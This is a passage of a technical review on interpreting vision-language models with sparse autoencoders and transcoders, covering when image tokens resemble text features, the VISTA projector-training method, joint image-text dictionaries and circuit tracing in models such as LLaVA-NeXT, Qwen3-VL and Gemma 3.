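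Salazar and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to the image tokens. Accuracy at recognising objects in photographs didn't fall, even though the swaps had shown that the model normally relied on those tokens. In another test, they replaced the picture with random noise but kept the activations at the question's positions from the run with the original picture. The model still recognised 82% of the objects. The question's positions therefore hold a copy of the information that the model can use when the image tokens are unavailable.

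This weakens the conclusion drawn from zeroing LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, since the model may not need them after layer 12 but still use them when they are present. Salazar and colleagues found broadly similar routes in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but blocking the question from attending to the image had a much larger effect there than in Qwen3-VL-4B. It reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming simple shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image, but had no effect on Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at this task.

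Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, provide more evidence of late use in newer models. They removed all image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of eight models and gave them problems that require longer answers. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers:

| Test | Nothing removed | Last 5 layers | Last 10 layers | Last 15 layers |
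|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics with diagrams) | 68.9 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 46.8 |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 39.7 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 21.0 |
| MMStar (mixed visual tasks) | 66.7 | 65.8 | 62.5 | 55.5 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 74.6 | 72.8 | 69.4 | 68.0 |

Removing the image tokens from the last five layers has little effect, but removing them from the last 15 lowers accuracy on WeMath by 22 points. The last 15 layers start 58% of the way through the model, after layer 21, whereas layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT is at 38%. A small drop is hard to interpret because a model that uses image tokens can also have a fallback route, but a large drop is stronger evidence that the model needed the tokens.

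How much the model relies on the image tokens also depends on how far it is into its answer. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image tokens from every layer after Qwen3-VL-4B had generated 50 tokens, its WeMath score fell by 8.6 points, but removing them after 200 tokens lowered it by less than 1 point. By then, the model's written reasoning probably contains most of what it needs from the picture.

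### Does a good late fit describe unused content?

The worry about late layers can be written as a short argument:

1. Text features fit image tokens well only in late layers.
2. The model takes what it needs from the image tokens in early and middle layers.
3. Therefore, where a text-trained dictionary fits the image tokens well, it may describe content that the model no longer uses.

The strongest evidence on when image tokens come to resemble text is the convergence that Venhoff and colleagues found near layer 18 of 26 in their Gemma model. The strongest evidence on when text positions attend to image tokens is the LLaVA-NeXT experiments combined with the knockout results on other LLaVA models. The gap between convergence at 69% of the way through the layers and a last important layer at 38% is wide, but the two figures come from different models. Venhoff and colleagues froze their language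 model and trained only a linear projector, whereas LLaVA-NeXT's developers also trained the language model. Training the language model on images could change both when image tokens come to resemble text and when text positions attend to them, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for the other model.

Each premise also has exceptions. Kravets and colleagues found that the fit does not improve in Llama's later layers, so Llama has no well-fitting layer for the argument to apply to. Qwen3-VL needs image tokens past its midpoint, and it appears to use them even later for object recognition. In a model like this, a dictionary that fits only in the later layers could still describe image information that the model is using.

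Even if both premises hold in the same model, features in late layers may still be useful, because the residual stream carries earlier content forward unless later layers overwrite it. A "cat" feature at layer 20 may correctly indicate what the text positions received at layer 8, but a feature for the colour of the sofa may describe something no text position used. Late features at image tokens are therefore better evidence of what the model extracted from a picture than of why it gave a particular answer.

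A researcher could test the argument in the frozen Gemma model, which has a text-trained dictionary for every layer. The test would repeat the swap experiment of Salazar and colleagues at each layer, first with the second picture's full image-token activations and then with the dictionary's reconstructions of them. If the full swap has little effect at the layers where the dictionary fits well, the argument is right for that model. If both swaps change the answer, the dictionary has captured content that the model still uses. If only the full swap changes it, the reconstruction has lost content the model uses. As a control, the researcher would replace the first picture's activations with their own reconstructions, because a poor reconstruction could disrupt the model whatever the picture shows.

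Running the same test at the question's positions would show whether the dictionary works better there. Those positions are a natural place to look for questions about how objects are arranged. But for an open question about what an object is, the results from Qwen3-VL suggest that a researcher who examined only those positions could miss the information that determines the answer.

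## Training the projector to fit a text dictionary

Venhoff and colleagues ended their study by asking how developers could make image tokens resemble text earlier in the model. Kravets and colleagues do this with VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), which keeps the text-trained dictionary fixed and trains the projector to produce image tokens that the dictionary can reconstruct.

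### The training objective

An ordinary projector learns only from the language model's errors in predicting captions and answers, measured by the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$. VISTA adds the dictionaries' squared error on the image tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e_v^l)-e_v^l\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e_v^l$ is the residual stream of the image tokens at layer $l$, $\text{SAE}_l(e_v^l)$ is its reconstruction, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies. The vision encoder, the language model and the dictionaries stay frozen, so training can lower the loss only by changing the projector, which has about 2.4 million parameters for CLIP and Gemma-2-2B. Training uses the same captions and instruction examples that Venhoff and colleagues used, and takes about 200 GPU-hours for the smaller language model and 290 for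 the larger ones.

Kravets and colleagues apply the constraint to the first five layers. They chose this number by testing several sets of layers with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B. Constraining more layers raised the matching rate up to a point, but constraining all 26 lowered it in the later layers. Five layers kept benchmark scores closest to those of the ordinary projector. They used the same setting for the other models without repeating the search.

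The added term is raw squared error, so the projector can lower it by shrinking the norms of image tokens as well as by turning the tokens towards text directions. Ordinary training seems to increase these norms, since *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that they grew much larger as a projector for Vicuna trained. VISTA therefore probably changes both the norm and the direction of image tokens, and Kravets and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

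### Labels improve, benchmarks vary

The constraint roughly tripled the matching rate with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, to 63%. Llama reached a similar rate, although its ordinary image tokens never fit its dictionaries. The training images were mostly photographs, but the matching rate was still 58% on 500 images from DomainNet, which includes clip art, sketches and paintings. On those images, the dictionaries activated about 69 features per image token, compared with 79 per text token, and the reconstruction errors were similar.

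The matching rate is better evidence than the error because the loss doesn't use the labels. The projector could satisfy the added term even if a picture of a dog activated features for contract law. The cross-entropy term presumably prevents this, since the frozen language model still has to describe a dog. Both projectors still need a test with shuffled pictures, because the constraint may change how often labels fit by chance.

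The effect on the model's answers depends mainly on the language model. These are the changes in GQA accuracy, in percentage points, when Kravets and colleagues added the constraint:

| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −2.0 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −5.5 | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +10.6 | +4.8 |

Scores on the perception part of MME, a broad test of vision-language models, followed the same pattern, falling in all six Gemma combinations and rising in all three Llama ones. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint helps Llama by acting as a regulariser, steering training away from poor solutions.

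Some of VISTA's gain in Llama could come from shorter image tokens. Li and colleagues, using a different training setup and no dictionary, added a normalisation layer after the projector so that image tokens started training at the average length of text tokens. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the simple version of the change lowered scores on two image benchmarks, so this benefit also depends on the language model. A projector trained to match only the length of text tokens would be a useful comparison.

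### Which patch activates the feature

A feature's label can fit the picture even when the feature is active in the wrong place. Kravets and colleagues tested for this on 380 COCO photographs. At each layer, they took the three most active features and the image token where each was strongest. They used a judge model to keep only the labels that named an object in the picture, then checked whether the token's patch lay inside COCO's annotated box for that object.

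With Gemma-2-2B, the patch was in the right box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's score may be no better than chance. Kravets and colleagues give no random baseline, but patches chosen at random would also score about 20% if the boxes cover a fifth of a typical picture.

They attribute the differences to how the encoders were trained. CLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions, which puts little pressure on it to keep information about an object at that object's patches, whereas DINOv2's training required it to preserve local content. The encoder also matters for dictionaries trained directly on vision encoders. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compared 60 of these across five encoders and found that the choice of encoder accounted for most of the variation in their results.

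### Removing and replacing objects

The causal test used 100 COCO photographs in which the target object filled 2% to 30% of the picture. Kravets and colleagues edited only the image tokens inside the object's bounding box. To remove a cat, they subtracted the dictionary's "cat" direction with a strength of 10. To replace it with a dog, they added the "dog" direction with the same strength. They made these edits in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama.

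A judge model compared the new description with the original. An edit scored 0 if it failed, 1 if it worked but the description also gained invented details, and 2 if it worked without them. A replacement counted as a failure if the old object was still in the description. These are the average scores without and with the constraint, next to the share of features in the right place:

| Encoder | Language model | Right place | Removal | Replacement |
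|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.702 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.13 → 0.91 |
| I-JEPA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
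| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 |
| CLIP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

The DINOv2 results are impressive, although the edits often had side effects. With Gemma-2-2B, 96 of the 100 removals worked, but 49 of those also added invented details. In one example, the cat on a couch became a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. Kravets and colleagues explain that subtraction leaves a gap at the edited patches, which the language model fills with something plausible. Even so, VISTA scored 35% higher on removal and 47% higher on replacement than the best methods that steer the vision encoder using dictionaries trained on images.

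The constraint improved the fit with all three encoders, but it did not always improve steering. Both steering scores rose in eight of the nine combinations but fell for CLIP with Gemma-2-2B, and CLIP's scores with Llama stayed close to zero. The fall with Gemma-2-2B is small enough that chance may explain some of it. It also hides a small improvement, since clean removals rose from 13 to 18 while removals with invented details fell from 20 to 4.

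The replacement scores follow localisation more closely. Among the six I-JEPA and CLIP combinations, those with a higher share of features in the right place never had a lower replacement score. This is partly because the test edits only the patches inside the box. But editing every image token didn't solve the problem for CLIP. When Kravets and colleagues tried this to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog, the model described a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence.

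### When the measuring instrument is the training target

Kravets and colleagues present the steering results as "causal evidence that visual tokens inhabit the text SAE manifold". The manifold is roughly the set of activations that the dictionary can describe with a few features.

The low reconstruction error isn't independent evidence for this claim, because VISTA's projector was trained to produce it. It mainly shows that the training worked, whereas a low error at image tokens in an ordinary model would be a finding about how the model represents images. The error in later layers is somewhat better evidence, since the constraint covers only the first five layers, but the later layers still depend on the output of the constrained ones.

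Training the projector to fit a text dictionary is a mild form of a disputed practice, using interpretability tools in training. The blog post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the main worry, that the tools may stop working as an independent check on a model if developers train against them. The post still defends research on the question because nobody yet knows the facts that determine whether such training does harm. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues for using the tools to shape training, but warns that many attempts fail because they work against what the model is learning from the data.

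VISTA's projector is linear, so it can't learn a separate way to lower the error for each image. This limits how far it can exploit the dictionary. A larger trainable network would have more ways to reach a low error without meaningful features.

Work on text gives another reason to distinguish how well a dictionary fits a model from what its features mean. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) froze a dictionary and trained small additions to the language model's weights so that the model would work better with reconstructions in place of its activations. With the Gemma Scope dictionaries, this closed 30 to 55% of the gap in next-word prediction caused by the reconstructions. In a separate test with their own dictionary, steering improved slightly, but the score for label quality barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830.

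The steering test is the right kind of evidence against circularity, because the loss never rewarded successful edits. Kravets and colleagues also checked on one photograph that the edit works through the image. Changing "cat" to "dog" at the image tokens gave a dog on the same couch, while the same change at the text tokens gave a dog playing in the grass with a cat.

The large gap between the constrained and ordinary models is harder to interpret, because the edit had a strength of 10 in both, and an edit of fixed size has less effect on a longer token. Krojer and colleagues found that DINOv2 gave the longest image tokens with every language model they tested, and that image tokens were much longer in Llama 3 than in OLMo. In the VISTA experiments, DINOv2 had the lowest scores of the three encoders with the ordinary projector and Gemma-2-2B, and ordinary Llama models scored almost zero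 throughout. Length could explain much of the improvement. Kravets and colleagues do not report scaling each edit to the length of the token, which would test this, or using random directions of the same strength, which would show how much depends on the dictionary.

Subtracting a fixed amount also does more than remove the feature's contribution. If the "cat" feature is active at 3, subtracting 10 leaves −7 along that direction, which may suppress the word "cat" even if other directions still carry information about the animal. Subtracting exactly what the feature contributes would be a cleaner test. Even then, it would test only one concept, whereas "inhabit" is a claim about the whole token. Replacing all the image tokens with their reconstructions, as Rajaram and colleagues did in LLaVA-NeXT, would test that broader claim.

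### Visual detail without a text feature

The constraint may also remove information. The toy photograph from earlier had the activation (3, 1, 4), and its dictionary had no feature for the third axis. Under VISTA, that third component adds 16 to the squared error, so training pushes it towards zero. If the component helps the model to write captions, the cross-entropy term counteracts this. The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but their real balance depends on the scale of the activations, which is unrelated to how useful the detail is.

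If the detail disappears, the dictionary becomes more accurate because the model has lost information. A photograph of a heron might become a token for "bird", and the label "birds" would describe everything the model has kept. Alternatively, the projector could move the detail into text features. A dictionary with 16,384 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space can produce almost any vector if enough directions are active. A mixture of text features could therefore represent a wall's texture with low error, but their labels would be misleading because they describe something else.

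Using early layers may make this worse, because the dictionaries there describe text that the model has barely processed. *Process then Retrieve* reports that image tokens, in contrast, arrive with their meaning already organised.

The benchmarks give mixed evidence of lost detail. On LLaVA-Bench's detailed-description questions, scores fell in five of the six Gemma combinations but rose in all three Llama ones. On POPE, the share of objects present that the model correctly reported fell from 74.5% to 62.4% with CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, but rose from 61.5% to 70.6% with DINOv2. These tests don't separate the effect of lost detail from any benefit of easier training. Training classifiers to detect texture or species from each projector's image tokens would measure the loss more directly.

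### A constrained model is a different model

In their summary for general readers, Kravets and colleagues write that they "taught the visual side" of the model to use the existing dictionary. There is no reason to expect a model without that training to use the dictionary in the same way. VISTA's 63% matching rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model with an ordinary projector, even if the encoder, language model and dictionary are identical. The study's unconstrained results, which are much worse, are the relevant ones for that model.

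Retraining an existing model's projector takes fairly little compute, but it creates a second model with different image tokens and sometimes different answers. With DINOv2 and Llama, the two versions differ by more than ten points on GQA. An explanation of the retrained model's mistake may not apply to the original, even when both give the same wrong answer. Kravets and colleagues also tested only linear projectors and frozen language models, while many released models use nonlinear projectors and fine-tuned language models. VISTA is mainly useful to developers who can choose, before release, to train a model whose image tokens a text dictionary can describe.

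## Dictionaries trained on images and text together

VISTA changes the model to suit a text dictionary. The alternative is to train a joint dictionary on activations at both image-token and text positions, so that it can have features for directions that text rarely produces. This helps with reconstruction, but the dictionary may still use separate features for the word "dog" and a dog in a photograph.

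### The joint dictionaries for LLaVA-NeXT

Rajaram and colleagues trained their joint dictionaries for LLaVA-NeXT 7B on ShareGPT4V, a dataset of 1.2 million captioned images. They trained one dictionary for each of five layers (8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), mixing image and text tokens in every batch. Each dictionary has about 32,000 features and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. On average, only five features are active at a position, compared with about 69 per image token for the text-trained dictionaries in the VISTA experiments.

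When reconstructions from jointly trained dictionaries replaced the model's activations at the image tokens, accuracy fell only a little, but it fell almost to chance when they replaced the activations at every position. Rajaram and colleagues suspect the larger drop occurred because the test questions differed from the training captions. If so, a joint dictionary needs varied text as much as it needs images.

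A separate test suggests that the features are relevant to the model's behavior. Rajaram and colleagues took the directions that steer the model from one ImageNet category to another and tried to rebuild each from a few dictionary features. Combinations of as few as 20 features steered about as well as the original directions. Features with positive weights responded to pictures of the target category, and those with negative weights responded to pictures of the starting category.

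Rajaram and colleagues measured how many features are shared between modalities by asking human raters to describe what activated a feature in text and, separately, in images, and then to say whether the two descriptions matched. The raters judged more features to be multimodal in later layers. The sample was small, with 25 dictionary features and 50 individual neurons, apparently per layer. For 25 features, the margin of error on a percentage can be about plus or minus 20 points. The share of multimodal neurons also rose with depth, so the trend probably comes from the model rather than from how the dictionaries were trained.

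### Why training can split a concept in two

Suppose that a concept has the unit-length direction $\phi$ in images and $\psi$ in text, with a cosine of $c$ between them, and that it is equally common and equally strong in both. A dictionary with two features for the concept can match both directions exactly. A dictionary with only one does best by pointing it halfway between them. Its squared cosine with each direction is then $(1+c)/2$, so the share of the concept's squared length that it misses in either modality is

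$$1-\frac{1+c}{2}=\frac{1-c}{2}$$

*Same Concept, Different Directions* estimates $c$ for models like CLIP, using 65 object categories from COCO. For each category, the researchers chose the feature that best identified it in a dictionary trained on images and the one that did so in a dictionary trained on captions. The average cosine between the two features was 0.489. Two separately trained dictionaries would differ somewhat even when trained on the same data, but image-text pairs were further apart than pairs from two image dictionaries or two text dictionaries.

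With a cosine of 0.489, a single compromise feature misses about 26% of the concept in each modality, while two features miss nothing. The sparsity penalty doesn't discourage the split, because only one of the two features has to be active on any given input. The paper proves more generally that, for a simplified dictionary with at least twice as many features as concepts, reconstruction is best when every image direction and every text direction has its own feature. With fewer features, the dictionary has to merge the directions whose merging adds the least reconstruction error, and these may belong to different concepts.

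A split dictionary can reconstruct activations very accurately and still mislead its users. Someone who used text examples to find a feature for "dog" would get one that stays inactive on photographs of dogs, and removing it would not affect the model's ability to recognise dogs in photographs.

### Single-modality features in embedding models

The clearest evidence of splitting comes from embedding models such as CLIP. These models turn each image or caption into a single vector, with matching images and captions placed close together, and do not write answers.

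Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained joint dictionaries on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using 600,000 vectors from COCO for each. They sorted the features by a modality score:

$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

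Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, averaged over images or over texts. A feature that is active only on images scores 1, one that is active only on text scores 0, and one that is equally active on both scores 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. Some scored around 0.5, but they were weak, and single-modality features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

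Such features might represent only whether an input is an image or text. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by measuring how well a vector's position along each feature's direction predicted the vector's modality. Many directions did little better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so they must represent something other than modality. However, the strongest features tended to predict modality well.

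A feature whose direction is unrelated to modality can still be active in only one modality, because of how the encoder selects features. Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features for each input, and "dog" scores 5 on both a photograph and its caption. On the caption, the other features score 8 and 3, so the dictionary keeps "dog". On the photograph, they score 8 and 7, so it drops "dog". Papadimitriou and colleagues explain their result by this kind of competition.

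They also looked for pairs of features that link the modalities. Their bridge score multiplies how strongly an image feature and a text feature are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine between the two features' directions. For instance, a visual feature for surfboards had high scores with a group of text features for related descriptions. A list of such pairs could be a useful addition to a joint dictionary, since a user could look up which text features to check alongside an image feature.

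Changing the data mixture didn't remove the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues tried seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image. More images gave the dictionary more image features, but the strongest features of both kinds stayed much the same. The random seed mattered more for rare concepts. When they trained five dictionaries on SigLIP2 with different seeds and paired up the most similar features, the average similarity was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 strongest features (of 4,096), which account for about 99% of the total activation. Features for concepts such as yaks are among the unstable ones, so a dictionary may lack one because of its seed.

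Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, seem to contradict this picture, since they describe most CLIP features as cross-modal. Their modality dominance score is similar, but it takes the ratio for each matching image and caption and then averages:

$$R(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{z^{\text{image}}_{jk}}{z^{\text{image}}_{jk}+z^{\text{text}}_{jk}}$$

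where $j$ runs over $m$ pairs and $k$ is the feature. The difference lies mainly in the cutoff. Yan and colleagues call a feature cross-modal if its score is within one standard deviation of the average score. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 68% of values meet that condition, whatever the features respond to. The average is not necessarily an even balance either, and in the original CLIP it leans towards text. A fixed cutoff, such as 0.4 to 0.6, would make the two studies easier to compare.

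### Generative models

These results may not carry over to models that generate answers. A generative model represents each picture with hundreds of image tokens instead of one vector, and it processes them with the same layers as words. Its training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly push an image's vector towards its caption's. Modality scores also depend on vector length, and Papadimitriou and colleagues first scaled all vectors to the same length. Without this scaling, a feature equally well aligned with image and text tokens at the input of LLaVA-1.5 would have a modality score of about 0.97 and look like a pure image feature, because the image token vectors there are about 37 times as long as the text token vectors.

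Studies of generative models have therefore compared what features mean in each modality. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 features in a joint dictionary for layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, a larger model described the five images and the five texts that activated it most. A feature counted as multimodal if two embedding models both gave the descriptions a similarity above 0.8. The study found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. The remaining features, over 2,000, had no usable description.

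The number of multimodal features depends heavily on the threshold. Among 249 features compared in this way, 223 passed at 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. The method may also make the descriptions too similar, because the model had access to the accompanying question and answer when describing the images, and to the image when describing the texts.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) found more overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but also many false matches. In an ordinary joint dictionary, 66 to 77% of the features they could describe had both an image meaning and a text meaning, depending on the layer. A judge model found the two meanings consistent for only 29 to 33% of these. Activity in both modalities is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents the same concept in both.

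The proportion of multimodal features rose with depth in LLaVA-NeXT, but the proportion of consistent features did not rise with depth in Qwen2.5-VL. The models may differ, but the small human sample and the automated judge are both reasons to give this disagreement little weight.

### Tying paired features together

If reconstruction alone favours splitting, the training objective needs a reason to share. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add one for matching images and captions. Let $z$ and $w$ be the feature activations for the two members of a pair. The extra term in the loss is

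$$\mathcal{L}_{gs}(z,w)=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

The penalty is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if the image and the caption each activate the same feature at 1, and 2 if they activate two different features at 1. During training, Kaushik and colleagues also hide the same random set of features from both members of a pair, so that both must be encoded with the same remaining features. Each modality has its own constant offset, which the dictionary subtracts before computing feature activations.

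A test of the result on CLIP classified images without further training, assigning each image to the category whose name had the most similar feature activations. If the dictionary were completely split into image features and text features, the similarity would always be zero and the method would fail.

| Test | Ordinary TopK dictionary | Group-sparse with hiding | CLIP without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
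| CIFAR-10 | 65.7% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.8% | 55.4% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet | 30.3% | 37.3% | 68.6% |

The method closes about 70% of the gap on CIFAR-10's ten broad categories but less than 20% on ImageNet's thousand, many of which are specific breeds and species. The shared features seem to cover common concepts much better than fine distinctions.

Kaushik and colleagues also introduce a score that combines modality with meaning. For each feature, it averages the similarity between the images and the texts that activate it, as measured by a separate embedding model, and gives more weight to strong activations. A feature scores 0 if it is never active in both modalities, and roughly 0 if its images and texts have nothing in common. This score is a better criterion for a shared feature than the modality score, which would give 0.5 to a feature that is equally active on photographs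 of pugs and on sentences about umpires. The new dictionaries had many more high-scoring features than ordinary dictionaries did.

They also prove that a split dictionary for such a space can be turned into one where every matching pair shares a feature. But the proof allows one new feature for every pair in the data, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of reasonable size can do this with meaningful features. *Same Concept, Different Directions* shows that when the image and text directions differ, the existing alignment losses it analyses reduce splitting only by making reconstruction worse. It instead trains separate dictionaries, then matches features that tend to be active on the same image-caption pairs. It reports that this improves both reconstruction and retrieval of images from text. *SAVERA* (2026) compromises by using one encoder for both modalities and a separate decoder for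 each, so a concept can have a single feature number but a different direction in each modality.

To apply the group-sparse loss to a generative model, researchers would have to decide what counts as a pair. A caption matches a whole picture, but the dictionary processes individual patches and words. The word "dog" may correspond to thirty patches or to none.

### Structure within the image

Liao and colleagues avoid the pairing problem by adding structure only on the image side. They divide each picture into regions by grouping patches that are close together and attend to each other. One penalty encourages each feature to be active in a single region, and another encourages the patches in a region to use the same few features. They expected that giving features cleaner image meanings would make their text meanings cleaner too.

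The features did fit regions better. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, while the explained variance stayed above 99%. The regions in this test come from the same grouping method as those in the penalty, so the improvement partly measures how well the training worked. Testing against annotated object outlines would be more independent.

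The effect on shared features is less encouraging. In this table, the last column is the product of the other two, and each cell gives the ordinary dictionary first and the structured one second:

| Layer | Features with both an image and a text meaning | Share of these whose meanings match | Matching features as a share of all described features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
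| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the improvement in the middle column. But the structured dictionary has fewer features with both kinds of meaning, so at three of the four layers a smaller share of its features have matching meanings. The combination of pugs and umpires is a real example from the structured dictionary, and another of its features responds to city skylines in pictures and Pomeranians in text. The dictionary also has some convincing shared features, including one for dogs with their tongues out.

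In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) organise visual features into a hierarchy. They train a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, so that features for trucks and jeeps can both belong to a broader "vehicle" feature. Training the two dictionaries together gave more coherent groups than clustering the features afterwards.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, Zhao and colleagues steered with ten of these groups on 100 COCO images each. Adding a group made the model mention the concept 71.0% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the best single feature and 11.1% for random ones. Subtracting it removed the concept 40.1% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best single feature. Some of the advantage may come from changing several features at once, though this may be necessary if the dictionary has divided a visual concept among many narrow features.

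However, this method doesn't solve splitting. For Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, the activations come from the vision encoder, before the model combines image and text, and Zhao and colleagues leave language features for future work. A second-level dictionary could in principle group the image and text features for "dog", but only if their directions were similar enough.

*SAE-V* (2025) uses the features of a joint dictionary to choose training data for the model. Each feature gets a cross-modal weight, which is the cosine similarity between the image tokens and the text tokens that activate it. The method scores each training example by summing the weights of its active features, then keeps the highest-scoring examples. The paper reports that this selects high-quality data. The sum is less useful as a measure of shared meaning, because an example can score highly by activating many features with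 modest weights.

### Tracing circuits from image to answer

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to study how Gemma 3 4B gets from a picture to a word, which a list of features doesn't show. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe what the MLP does, and researchers can trace how a feature in one layer affects features in later ones.

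For a given prompt, Yang and colleagues replaced all 34 MLPs with transcoders and held the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much $t$ changes per unit of $s$. The result is a graph that leads from the image tokens to the predicted word. Human experts then grouped similar features to make it readable. The graph also includes the errors of the transcoders, so the parts they fail to describe remain visible.

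The training data combined ordinary text, captioned ImageNet pictures, and questions about images. Transcoders trained on this mixture had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at every layer than transcoders trained only on text. But Yang and colleagues measured each kind of transcoder on its own type of data, so the comparison doesn't show how well text-trained transcoders fit images. The mixed data also has greater variance, which by itself lowers FVU.

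Features that combined a visual and a verbal concept appeared only from around layer 20. Before that, most features belonged to one modality, except for some that represented simple content such as numerals. Wybitul and colleagues found that image and text directions in the same model partly overlap from layer 1. Both results can be right, because a dictionary may use separate features for directions that overlap only partly.

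Some of the circuits plausibly explain specific answers. A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, probably because the animals look alike, and a picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles. With a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", suppressing the visual features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed the later features and the output to Earth. A picture of a hand with six fingers led to the answer "five" through a visual feature for hands, and Yang and colleagues found no feature for six in that graph. They suspect the vision encoder did not represent the extra finger strongly enough.

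The interventions were run on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and their effects were judged by inspection, so the results may not hold exactly for the original model. The graphs also often contained several nearly identical visual features. A joint dictionary may therefore split a concept among several image features as well as between image and text, and removing one image feature may have little effect.

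### Why image features are harder to name

Image features are harder to label than text features. If a text feature is active on "puppy" and "spaniel", the label is almost obvious from those words. An image feature is active on sets of patches, and a set may show part of an object, several objects, or an area whose content the encoder has mixed with the rest of the picture. Someone has to work out what each set shows before looking for what the sets have in common.

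Liao and colleagues compared two ways of labelling features automatically. When they asked a vision-language model to summarise the highlighted parts of several images directly, it produced a usable summary for 66.4% of the features at layer 5. When one model described each image separately and another summarised the descriptions, the figure was 98.8%. These percentages don't measure whether the summaries were correct. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the direct method found nothing in common between the images, while the two-step method gave "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

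Giving the labeller context also helps. A common method blacks out every patch where the feature is inactive, which can leave fragments that nobody could identify. Lanza and colleagues kept the black mask but supplied each image's question and answer. The share of visual descriptions that best matched their own images, according to CLIP, rose from 15% to 45%. However, the labeller may take the name from the text. If every example of a feature for wet surfaces comes with a question about dogs, the labeller may call the feature "dogs".

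Some image features may have no good name. Yan and colleagues found one in CLIP that responded to repeating patterns of various shapes and colours, and another that responded to very different objects with some ocean blue in them. The texts that activated these features had much less in common than the images did. "Repeating patterns" is a reasonable label for the first feature, but it doesn't specify which patterns activate it, and a longer description might not either.

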